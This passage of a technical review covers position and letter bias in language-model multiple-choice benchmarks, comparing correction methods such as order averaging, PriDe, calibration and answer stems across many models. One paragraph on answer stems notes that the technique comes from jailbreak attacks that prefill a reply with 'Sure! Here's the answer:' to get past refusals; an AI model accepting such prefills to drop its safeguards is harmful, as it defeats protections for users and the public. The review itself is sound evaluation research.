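| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 95.8 | 6.1 |
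| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of the MMLU questions when the options were reordered, but its accuracy hardly depended on where the correct answer was, with an RStd of only 0.4 points. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, its RStd fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

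Larger models change their answers less often when options are reordered, but some still do. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared original and shuffled options on 1,037 questions from practice tests for US law school admission. Shuffling changed the results of leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and those of small models on 25% to 30%. Gains and losses were about equal, so overall accuracy barely changed. The paper interprets this balance as a sign of random variation, but the order itself could also help on some questions and hurt on others.

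The placement ranges that Li and colleagues measured on MMLU imply that, when answering directly without examples, DeepSeek-V4 changed its answer on at least 8.1% of questions and GPT-5.2 on at least 3.6%.

Closed models may also give different answers to the same prompt, which inflates the flip rate. To check for this, Ok and colleagues asked the three OpenAI models they tested each MMLU question a second time with the options in the original order.

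| Model | Flip rate over four rotations (%) | Answer changed on repeating one order (%) | Answer changed between two orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2 | 16.8 | 21.0 |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering had a statistically clear effect beyond that of repetition. Much of its 34% flip rate may still come from ordinary variation between replies. Without the repeated run, the whole rate would have looked like sensitivity to order. The LSAT comparison would be easier to interpret if it also had a repeated run. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, repeated one of its smaller tests in a fixed order with three leading models. For xAI's Grok 4, reordering changed the score more than repetition did.

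### How a ceiling hides the effect

A model that gets nearly everything right can show only a small effect of order, even if it has a strong letter preference. The table shows how quickly the limit on flips falls as accuracy rises. It gives the largest possible values on a four-option test when the tester uses all four rotations.

| Average accuracy | Largest flip rate or placement range | Largest share of answers on A |
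|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 35% |
| 95% | 20% | 30% |
| 99% | 4% | 26% |

The last column follows from the rotations, which put the correct option at A a quarter of the time. At most 25% of answers can therefore be both correct and A. If every wrong answer is also A, a model with 99% accuracy chooses A 26% of the time. On a 1,000-question test in a single random order, the share of A has a standard error of 1.4 points, so even this worst-case excess of one point would be within chance variation.

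A model's answers can change less often on an easier test even if its preference for a letter is just as strong. Suppose a model adds half a logit to A. This can change its answer only when the correct option leads by less than half a logit. If the lead is that small on 30% of questions on a hard test and 1% on an easy one, the same preference can change many more answers on the hard test. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rates of 20% on MMLU and 6% on ARC Challenge fit this pattern, although the tests also differ in other ways.

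Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for position bias on five MMLU subjects, using every order of the options and 24,000 requests. The study detected differences in accuracy between positions only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Sometimes accuracy fell steadily from A to D, and sometimes it dropped mainly at D. Tamba says the leading models score above this range on standard MMLU, and concludes that a null result there does not show they are unbiased, because the bias cannot be measured.

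The upper limit makes sense, but its exact position depends on the number of questions and the statistical test. If every model saw every order equally often, 24,000 requests would allow only 50 questions per subject, and a larger test could detect a smaller effect. The lower limit is harder to generalise because weak open models often have large, easily measured preferences for certain letters. For example, Khan and colleagues found that Qwen3 0.6B, with an accuracy of 49%, chose letters more unevenly than Qwen3 1.7B, with an accuracy of 67%.

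*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models well. On such a test, reordering the options can do little harm to the score of a model near 100%. But the same model may be less stable on harder questions, where its leading options are closer in probability. To find out, a tester has to reorder the options on a test the model often gets wrong.

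## Correcting for letter and order effects

A tester can correct for letter and order effects without changing the model. One way is to ask each question with the options in several orders and combine each option's probabilities, so that every option appears under the favoured letters. Another is to estimate the model's preference for each letter and divide that letter's probability by it. Developers can also change the model by removing parts of it or training it further.

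### Averaging over orders

In order averaging, the tester asks the same question under M orders of its options, traces each letter's probability back to the option it stood for, and takes the mean:

score(o) = (1/M) × Σ p(letter of option o in order m).

The method counters both letter and position preferences, and it can be used without knowing what causes them. But the full average requires running the model on every order of the options. Four options have 24 orders and five have 120, so Zheng and colleagues did not attempt it on their five-option test. The usual substitute is to average over only the n rotations of a question's n options, which put each option under each letter once. Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other sets of n orders that have this property.

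Averaging requires probabilities, which some services don't return. Zheng and colleagues estimated them for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers to each prompt and using the letters' frequencies. A majority vote over the orders requires less sampling, and Hanna and Feng used one for the models they accessed through online services.

Khan and colleagues measured the benefit on 1,200 questions from four tests. Averaging the four rotations raised Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% and Qwen3 1.7B's from 67.4% to 71.2%. Most of the gain came from adding one extra order. Calibration improved more than accuracy, with expected calibration error falling from 18% to 3% for the smaller model and from 24% to 8% for the larger one. When a model chooses different options in different orders, no option gets a high average probability, so answers that depend on the order no longer receive high confidence.

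Averaging over rotations doesn't remove every effect of order. The average is the same whichever rotation the tester starts from, but reversing the list gives four other orders, with their own average. The two averages still gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders. One possible reason is that rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other.

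Khan and colleagues also compared three ways of combining results across orders: the mean probability, the mean log-probability and a majority vote. All three gave similar accuracy, but the mean log-probability left the fewest disagreements between the two sets of rotations. This makes sense if a letter preference adds a fixed amount to that letter's logit. Each option then receives every letter's amount once over a full set of rotations, so the preference cancels exactly in the mean log-probability but only approximately in the mean probability.

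### PriDe

PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", is Zheng and colleagues' alternative that requires less computation. It estimates the model's letter preference from a small sample of reordered questions, then corrects the rest of the test with one forward pass per question.

The method assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things, the model's prior for that letter and its belief in the option the letter stands for:

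p(ℓ | order) = prior(ℓ) × belief(option at ℓ) / Z(order).

Z(order) rescales the products so that they add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(ℓ | order) = log prior(ℓ) + log belief(option at ℓ) − log Z(order).

Now average both sides over the n rotations while keeping the letter ℓ fixed. Each option appears under ℓ exactly once, so the belief term averages to the same value for every letter. The Z term does too, because it depends only on the order. The result is

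average of log p(ℓ) = log prior(ℓ) + constant.

The prior is therefore the geometric mean of the letter's probability over the rotations, rescaled so that the letters add up to one. If G(ℓ) is that geometric mean,

prior(ℓ) = G(ℓ) / Σ G(k),

where the sum runs over all the letters k. The calculation doesn't use the answer key.

In practice, the tester picks a sample of questions, commonly 5% of the test, and runs all their rotations. These questions get order-averaged answers, and each one also yields an estimate of the prior. The tester averages these estimates into a single prior for the whole test. Every other question needs only its original order, and its corrected score is

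score(ℓ) = p(ℓ) / prior(ℓ).

### A two-option example

Suppose the radiator question had only two options, light and heat. The model's belief is 0.4 for light and 0.6 for heat, which favours the right answer, but its prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

| Order | Products for A and B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. light, B. heat | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.39 | light (wrong) |
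| A. heat, B. light | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 | heat (right) |

The model answers A both times. To recover the prior, the tester takes the geometric mean of each letter's two probabilities, which is √(0.609 × 0.778) = 0.688 for A and √(0.391 × 0.222) = 0.295 for B. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.70 and 0.30, the prior the example started with.

Dividing the first row by the prior gives 0.609/0.7 = 0.87 for light and 0.391/0.3 = 1.30 for heat, or 0.40 and 0.60 after rescaling. The second row gives the same beliefs, so the corrected answer is heat in both orders. Plain order averaging also favors heat, but it gives 0.42 for light and 0.58 for heat rather than the exact beliefs.

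### Where PriDe's assumptions can fail

The example works perfectly because it follows PriDe's assumptions. One is that an option's probability, once letter bias is removed, doesn't depend on the order of the list. That can't be strictly true of a transformer, which processes each option without information from the later ones.

PriDe also applies the same prior to every question. Suppose the same model had no letter preference on another question and gave 0.6 to the correct option at A and 0.4 to the option at B. Dividing by 0.7 and 0.3 and rescaling to sum to 1 would change these to 0.39 and 0.61, so the corrected answer would be B, which is wrong.

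Zheng and colleagues found that the priors were stable when estimated from 2% to 20% of a test. A prior estimated on one group of subjects also reduced bias on others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different, such as when a prior from MMLU's humanities questions was used on ARC. They recommend estimating the prior again when the type of question changes.

PriDe mostly changes answers the model was unsure about, and the new answer is usually the model's original first or second choice. Averaging over rotations changes answers more drastically, including some the model gave with high confidence.

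### Contextual and batch calibration

Other methods estimate the prior without reordering anything. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compared several of them on classification tasks, using Google's PaLM 2 models.

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the content of the question with a placeholder such as "N/A" and reads the label probabilities. Any preference that remains should come from the prompt and the labels, so the tester divides it out:

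score(ℓ) = p(ℓ | question) / p(ℓ | "N/A").

This requires one extra pass for each prompt, and the placeholder may be less neutral than it looks. In one task, the model had to judge whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model favored "yes", apparently because the two texts matched. The estimated prior therefore included the model's response to the placeholders as well as its preference for a label. A lettered question whose options all read "N/A" might cause a similar problem.

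Domain-context calibration instead uses random words from the task's texts and averages over 20 such inputs. Zhou and colleagues found that it failed on the same task, and they suspect that random words can also form accidental relations with each other or with the examples in the prompt.

Their own method, batch calibration, takes the average over the real questions. For N questions,

prior(ℓ) = (1/N) × Σ p(ℓ | question i).

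This correction needs no extra passes, since the tester has already computed all these probabilities. It had the best average result of the methods compared on 13 classification tasks, with one solved example in the prompt. Those tasks have fixed classes such as positive and negative, so the result is only indirect evidence about lettered options.

Batch calibration assumes that the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. If A is correct on 40% of the questions, even an unbiased model will give A a high average probability, and the correction will wrongly penalise A. A tester can avoid this by averaging over all the rotations of a sample of questions, as Ok and colleagues did. In the radiator example, their version estimates the prior as 0.69 and 0.31 and the beliefs as 0.41 and 0.59, very close to the true values.

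### Multiplying an order and its reverse

The reversal product, from Wei and colleagues, uses only two orders. The tester asks the question with the options in the original order and again in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities that each option receives:

score(o) = p(letter of o in the original order) × p(letter of o in the reverse order).

In the radiator example, light scores 0.609 × 0.222 = 0.135 and heat scores 0.391 × 0.778 = 0.304, so the product also picks heat. For GPT-3.5, using the product raised accuracy on six tests by 2.3 to 4.6 points over the average for the two orders used separately. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.8%.

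With four options, the product can't cancel every letter preference. Reversing the list moves the option at A to D and the option at B to C, and vice versa. Each option therefore appears under both letters of a pair, either A and D or B and C, and the average of the preferences for those two letters remains. The table shows this for four invented preferences, in logits.

| Preference | A | B | C | D | Left on options at A or D | Left on options at B or C |
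|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from A to D | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C over B and D | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Averaging the scores from the original and reversed orders removes a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but leaves a preference for the outer letters intact. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for the options listed first and last. The radiator example is an easy case because it has only two options. Reversing them swaps A and B, so any fixed letter preference cancels.

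Ok and colleagues tested this by adding preferences of known shape to models' logits on MMLU. The steady and alternating preferences changed none of the answers from the reversal product, but the preference for outer letters remained almost in full. PriDe largely removed all the shapes after its prior was re-estimated. On average, about half of a model's own preference on four-option tests is of the kind that reversal doesn't remove.

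The methods differ greatly in cost. The table shows the number of forward passes needed for MMLU's 14,079 test questions.

| Method | Passes per four-option question | Passes for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, or batch calibration | 1 | 14,079 |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1.15 on average | 16,191 |
| Reversal product | 2 | 28,158 |
| Average over rotations | 4 | 56,316 |
| Average over all orders | 24 | 337,896 |

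### How the corrections compare

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues compared the methods that need less computation on their 41 open models, using benchmarks with at least three options. They estimated the priors from 5% of the questions and tested every method on the rest. The flip rate and skew columns show typical proportional changes, converted from the study's average changes in logarithms. Rank reversals are the share of model pairs that change places in at least one rotation.

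| Method | Placement range (points) | Change in flip rate | Change in skew | Rank reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | – | 15.4% | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 0% | −32% | 15.4% | +0.5 |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 | −3% | −39% | 15.4% | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | −42% | −24% | 10.6% | +2.8 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | −42% | −37% | 10.6% | +2.9 |
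| Batch calibration, then reversal product | 4.6 | −43% | −46% | 10.5% | +2.9 |

PriDe and the reversal product both cut the placement range roughly in half. PriDe does this by making the changing answers less concentrated on the favoured letters, without reducing how many answers change. The reversal product mainly reduces the number of changes. It eliminates about a third of all flips; the table's figure is higher, at 42%, because it weights each model's percentage reduction equally, however often the model flips.

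After PriDe's correction, about 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started, so the overall flip rate barely changed. If the letter prior were the only cause of flips and PriDe estimated it exactly, no flips would remain. Most flips must therefore come from something that a single prior for the whole test can't capture, such as preferences that vary from question to question.

This explains why PriDe didn't reduce rank reversals. Two models can swap ranks only if some of their answers change with the order of the options, and PriDe doesn't change how many answers do. A tester who mainly wants a stable ranking should use the reversal product, and can add one of the priors to narrow the placement range further. Combining PriDe with batch calibration adds little because both remove the same kind of preference.

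Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, found a case where PriDe increased order sensitivity. Decision models read a question and its options and return a probability for each option, using a special output layer instead of letter tokens. The researchers built one from Qwen3 1.7B and measured the gap between its average accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every order tested. Across seven datasets, PriDe widened this gap from 10.4 to 12.5 points, while averaging over two, four and eight random orders narrowed it to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5.

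PriDe did most of its damage on three small datasets. Two had only 200 questions each, so a 5% sample was ten questions, too few to estimate a reliable prior over dozens of positions. The researchers had also spread the correct options evenly over all positions in the training data, which probably left little general preference to remove. These results suggest that PriDe is unreliable with small samples and long option lists, more than that it fails on ordinary four-option tests. On MMLU, PriDe barely changed the gap, which went from 9.1 to 9.3 points.

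### Stable answers and correct answers

A correction can make a model choose the same option in every order even when that option is wrong. In Ok and colleagues' comparison, the reversal product raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

The product stopped about 16% of questions from flipping. Roughly three fifths of these settled on the correct option and two fifths on a wrong one, which accounts for the 6.2 points. The questions that settled correctly raised accuracy by much less than their share of the test, because the model had already answered them correctly in some of the rotations.

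In nine out of ten cases, the wrong option was the one the model had already chosen most often across the different orders. About two fifths of the newly stable wrong answers came from questions that the model had got wrong in every rotation. For these, the product only stopped the model from switching between wrong options, so accuracy did not fall. For the rest, the model lost some right answers that had depended on a favourable order.

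Testers can't judge a correction by its flip rate alone. A majority vote over a fixed set of orders gives one answer per question, so its flip rate is zero by definition, whatever its accuracy.

Hanna and Feng studied this problem in August 2026 using written answers from four models, and found that accuracy and order stability did not consistently rise or fall together. One of their methods hid the options while the model wrote a short answer, then had a model match that answer to an option. The table shows the percentage-point changes on MMLU compared with asking directly.

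| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.3 | −7.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −5.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.3 | −5.3 | +3.3 |

GPT-4.1 mini became more stable at almost the same accuracy, while Qwen lost accuracy and didn't become more stable. Llama changed its answers less often, but its accuracy came to depend more on which letter was correct.

When the researchers matched the hidden-option answers by text similarity instead of with a model, the order of the options could not affect the result, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy fell sharply. They also had the models score each option separately from 0 to 100. This removes the effect of order too, but ties then decided whether the answer counted as correct on 5% to 21% of MMLU questions, depending on the model. Separate scoring also did badly on options such as "all of the above".

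Averaging over rotations did better. A majority vote over the rotations, with the model reasoning before each answer, gave the highest accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. Part of the gain came from the reasoning, which letter scoring doesn't allow.

### Extra orders or higher precision

Each extra order costs another forward pass, and a tester or user with limited hardware might spend that computation in other ways. In November 2026, Khan and colleagues compared order averaging with storing the model's weights at higher precision. Weights normally take 16 bits each, and rounding them to fewer bits makes each pass cheaper because the computer has less data to read. The researchers defined the cost of K orders with b-bit weights as

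cost = K × (b + 0.25)/16,

where the extra 0.25 bits store the scale used for rounding each group of 64 weights. One pass with the original 16-bit weights costs 1.

| Weights | Orders averaged | Cost | Qwen3 0.6B accuracy (%) | Qwen3 1.7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 | 1.00 | 49.4 | 67.4 |
| 8 bits | 2 | 1.03 | 52.4 | 70.2 |
| 6 bits | 1 | 0.39 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| 6 bits | 2 | 0.78 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
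| 6 bits | 4 | 1.56 | 55.9 | 72.0 |
| 4 bits | 1 | 0.27 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| 4 bits | 4 | 1.06 | 47.8 | 66.8 |

For both models, rounding the weights to six bits and averaging over up to four answer orders worked best for a fixed amount of compute. Rounding to four bits lowered accuracy by more than averaging could restore with the same compute. At three bits, both models scored close to chance, and averaging over four orders hardly helped because little knowledge was left to recover.

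Oddly, the six-bit models scored slightly higher than the originals even with one order. The researchers suggest that rounding may have weakened the letter preference by chance, but they didn't test this. Comparing two orders at eight bits with one order at 16 bits avoids this problem, because eight-bit rounding slightly lowered accuracy. The two setups require nearly the same amount of computation, and the extra order still added about three points for both models.

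The exact rule may not carry over to other models. Khan and colleagues tested only two small ones, with a simple rounding method that loses more at low precision than better methods do. Their formula for computing resources also ignores that all the orders of a question can be run together, so that the computer reads the weights only once. Extra orders then require far fewer resources, and averaging is worth using at any precision that leaves the model some knowledge.

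### Changing the model itself

Node pruning, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes parameters that contribute to selection bias. A related method, UniBias, switches off attention heads and parts of the MLPs that seem to cause it. Both need access to the weights and risk removing something useful along with the bias.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* reports results for UniBias that show this risk. With Qwen3 8B, UniBias raised consistency from 79.6% to 81.0% on a small version of MMLU, but lowered it from 73.8% to 45.9% on RewardBench, where the model chooses the better of two replies.

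Fine-tuning can reduce flips on the kind of question used in training, but it may not help with other kinds. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The table compares the original model with one trained on the same dataset as the test and one trained on MedMCQ, a set of medical exam questions.

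| Test | Measure (%) | Original | Trained on same dataset | Trained on MedMCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answers that changed | 51.7 | 13.7 | 41.3 |
| ARC | Accuracy | 51.8 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| TeleQnA | Answers that changed | 55.7 | 33.1 | 45.1 |
| TeleQnA | Accuracy | 45.4 | 38.3 | 41.5 |
| QASC | Answers that changed | 65.4 | 12.6 | 90.4 |
| QASC | Accuracy | 48.9 | 95.1 | 24.4 |

Training on medical questions made answers more stable but less accurate on ARC and TeleQnA, a set of telecommunications questions. On QASC, a set of school science questions, the same training made the model change nearly all its answers and halved its accuracy. Training on QASC itself almost doubled accuracy, a gain far too large to come only from correcting for order. The model must also have learned facts, how to use the letters, or patterns specific to the dataset.

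A simpler approach is to shuffle the options during training. Liu and colleagues trained their decision model for four passes through the data, with a new random order each time. The gap between its average accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every order was 9.5 points, compared with 14.2 points for a model trained for four passes without shuffling. The original model, which had less training, had a gap of 10.4 points, so the repeated training made the model more sensitive to order, and shuffling more than offset this.

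Permutation-aware GRPO uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for answering consistently when the options are reordered. In ordinary GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a model writes several answers to one prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The permutation-aware version groups answers to the same question with its options in five orders: the four rotations and the reversed list. An answer gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It gets another +1 if it matches the most common choice across all the orders, and −1 if it doesn't or if there is a tie. The total also includes small rewards for length and format.

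This reward can favour stability over correctness. Leaving aside length and format, a wrong answer that matches the majority gets −1 + 1 = 0, the same as a correct answer that differs from the majority. If a model usually picks the same wrong option, the consistency reward reinforces that choice, and only the correctness reward counteracts it.

In practice, accuracy did not fall much. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on the small version of MMLU, over all 24 orders. Consistency is the same measure as PPA, the average share of orders in which the model picks its most common choice.

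| Method | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.2 | 68.9 |
| PriDe | 59.7 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 67.3 | 77.9 |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 67.9 | 81.9 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO. The permutation-aware version added 0.6 points of accuracy and 4.0 points of consistency. These differences are uncertain because the test may have only 100 questions, as its whole-percentage majority-vote scores suggest. The permutation-aware version added more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Qwen3 8B's consistency rose from 63.2% with ordinary GRPO to 72.4%.

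The most complete solution, tree attention, changes how the model processes the list of options. Liu and colleagues found that it removes the effect of order entirely in a single pass. The model processes each option using the question but not the other options, and position numbers start at the same value for every option, so their order can't affect the answer. A decision model trained with tree attention had the same average accuracy as the original, 67.9%. Adding tree attention to the original without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

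Tree attention suits decision models because their output layer scores each option directly. Under letter scoring, the options would still have different letters, so the scores could still favor A even if the model had no information about position.

### What a corrected score describes

Corrections applied after a model runs don't change its weights, but they do change what the score measures. Qwen3 0.6B averages 49.4% accuracy over single orders of the answer options, and 54.8% when the results from four orders are combined. A user who asks the model a question once should expect 49.4% accuracy, and should expect 54.8% only if they also run it on four orders and combine the results.

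A tester who only wants to stop a lucky order from helping one model can average the accuracies over the rotations instead of combining the probabilities. This takes the same number of passes and measures the model as people normally use it. The combined score is more useful for estimating how much the model knows, because it removes some of the errors that come from the format. Publishing both scores would show how much difference the correction made.

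With PriDe and batch calibration, the corrected answer to one question depends on the other questions in the sample. Two testers with different samples may get slightly different scores from the same model, so a report should state how the tester chose the sample and give the estimated prior.

Pruning or further training changes the model, and the new score measures the changed model. Permutation-aware GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 54.2% to 67.9%, but it used MMLU's training questions, so part of the rise reflects practice with the same kind of test. The higher figure is a fair result for the trained model, but not a corrected score for the Llama 3.1 8B that Meta released.

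## When the letter score and the written answer disagree

Order averaging and prior correction adjust the probabilities of the answer letters. Neither helps if those probabilities have little to do with the answer the model would write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. In first-token misalignment, the most likely next token isn't an answer letter, because the model would start with a phrase like "I believe the answer is A". In first-token misinterpretation, the token is a letter but is used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C".

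### How rescaling hides the problem

Letter scoring returns one of the permitted letters even when all of them are unlikely. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to one makes this harder to notice because it discards the option mass, which is the total probability on the letters.

Cappelletti and colleagues checked how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a permitted letter. On MMLU, this was true of 9.5% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.7% for Microsoft's Phi-4. It was never true for Gemma 7B or Gemma 2 9B, whose most likely token was always "The". Letter scoring still produced an answer to every question, with accuracies of 63.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 76.4% for Phi-4, 45.9% for Gemma 7B and 33.9% for Gemma 2 9B. A model can therefore usually rank the correct letter above the other three, as Phi-4 did, even when its most likely token is rarely a letter.

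Misinterpretation mainly affects the letter A, because "A" is also an English word. Ten-option tests have the same problem with I, since many replies begin with "I think". Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30 and C 0.20, but two thirds of A's probability comes from replies such as "A possible answer could be C". Only 0.10 supports option A, which is less than C's 0.20, but letter scoring still records A. Option mass doesn't reveal this error, because it includes the probability of the article "A".

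### How often the two answers differ

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter with the written reply on each question. It tested six instruction-tuned models on MMLU and on 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a set of Pew Research Center survey questions. A trained classifier matched each reply to an option or marked it as a refusal. On the opinion questions, the classifier agreed with human labels 99% of the time, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

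The table gives their MMLU results in percent. The prompt told the models to give only a single letter.

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct 0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct 0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
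| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Comparing accuracies understates how often the two methods disagree, because the letter is correct in some disagreements and the written answer is correct in others. Llama 2 70B's two accuracies are 1.7 percentage points apart, but its letter and written answer differ on 13.2% of questions.

On the opinion questions, the mismatch fell from 66.2% for Llama 2 7B to 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Telling the models to start with a single letter, instead of just to select an option, reduced the mismatch for every model except Mistral 0.2, but did not remove it. Giving an example of the answer format left a larger mismatch than that instruction did for five of the six models. The example ended in "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers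 were spread more evenly, so the example distorted the letter probabilities more than the written answers.

Refusals account for part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the opinion questions and every MMLU question on moral scenarios. Its written accuracy on moral scenarios was therefore zero, while letter scoring marked those questions as usual. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts 895 of these questions, about 6% of MMLU, so most of the model's 51% mismatch must have other causes.

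### Which answer is more stable

In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested how well the two kinds of answer withstand small changes to the prompt. They added typos to MMLU questions, swapped letters or words, and shuffled the options. They measured stability by the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

where P(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if the runs split evenly between two answers. For changes to the wording, the researchers first took a majority vote over five option orders, so that the order itself had less influence.

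| Model | Answers that differ (%) | Words swapped, letter | Words swapped, written | Options shuffled, letter | Options shuffled, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B 0.2 | 10.2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were clearly more stable for the first three models. (The figures for written answers from Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B are identical for all three changes of wording, which may be a copying error, but their figures for shuffled options differ.) Mistral's two answers agreed on about nine questions in ten and were about equally stable. The researchers conclude that the methods are similarly robust where they agree, though this is based on one model out of four.

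Some of the instability came from reading the letter scores at the wrong token. Llama 2 began its replies with a separate space token, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before the letter. Reading Llama's second token and Gemma's third made the letter answers slightly more stable, but the written answers were still more stable. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the written answers also showed less selection bias than letter scores corrected with PriDe.

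The two methods can also agree closely in newer models. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) compared the most probable letter with the first generated token on *MORABLES*, a test in which models choose the moral of a fable. On 100 fables, Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0% by letter probability and 70.0% by generated token, while GPT-4o scored 81.5% and 83.0%. Both differences are well within sampling error. This shows that both models reliably began with a letter, but it can't show whether a longer reply would have ended with a different answer.

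### Answer stems

A simple remedy for misalignment is to start the model's reply with an answer stem, such as "The correct option is:", and compare the probabilities of the answer letters right after it. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, in which an attacker starts the reply with words like "Sure! Here's the answer:" to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

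Cappelletti and colleagues tested a stem on eight instruction-tuned models and 14 benchmarks. Their default stem was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They also tried telling the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent, how often the most likely token was a permitted letter, and the stem's average gain in points across the 14 benchmarks.

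| Model | No stem | Instruction | Stem | Letter most likely, no stem | Letter most likely, stem | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 25.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 45.9 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 14.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 10.7 | 41.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 | 9.5 | 99.3 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 57.5 | 55.9 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 89.9 | 3.4 |
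| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 66.0 | 27.6 | 61.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 85.9 | 97.0 | 2.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 62.1 | 57.0 | 63.9 | 37.1 | 55.3 | 1.8 |

The stem raised MMLU accuracy for all eight models. The instruction lowered it for four, but for Gemma 2 9B it raised accuracy nearly as much as the stem did. The stem sometimes lowered accuracy on other benchmarks. Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions.

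Even with a stem, Phi-4's most likely next token was a letter on only 41% of MMLU questions. This may be partly because the default stem ends in a space, and tokenisers usually attach a space to the letter that follows it.

Stems also seem to reduce misinterpretation. The researchers counted the different tokens that came second when the first token was a permitted letter. A letter given as an answer should be followed by a full stop, a bracket or the end of the reply, but the article "A" can precede almost any noun. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, their figures imply about 42 different second tokens without the stem and about 5 with it.

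The exact wording made little difference on MMLU, where the standard deviation of accuracy across ten stems was below one point for every model. On Moral Stories it ranged from about 3 to 9 points, so a tester should try more than one wording on questions of judgement.

### Whether a stem reveals or changes the answer

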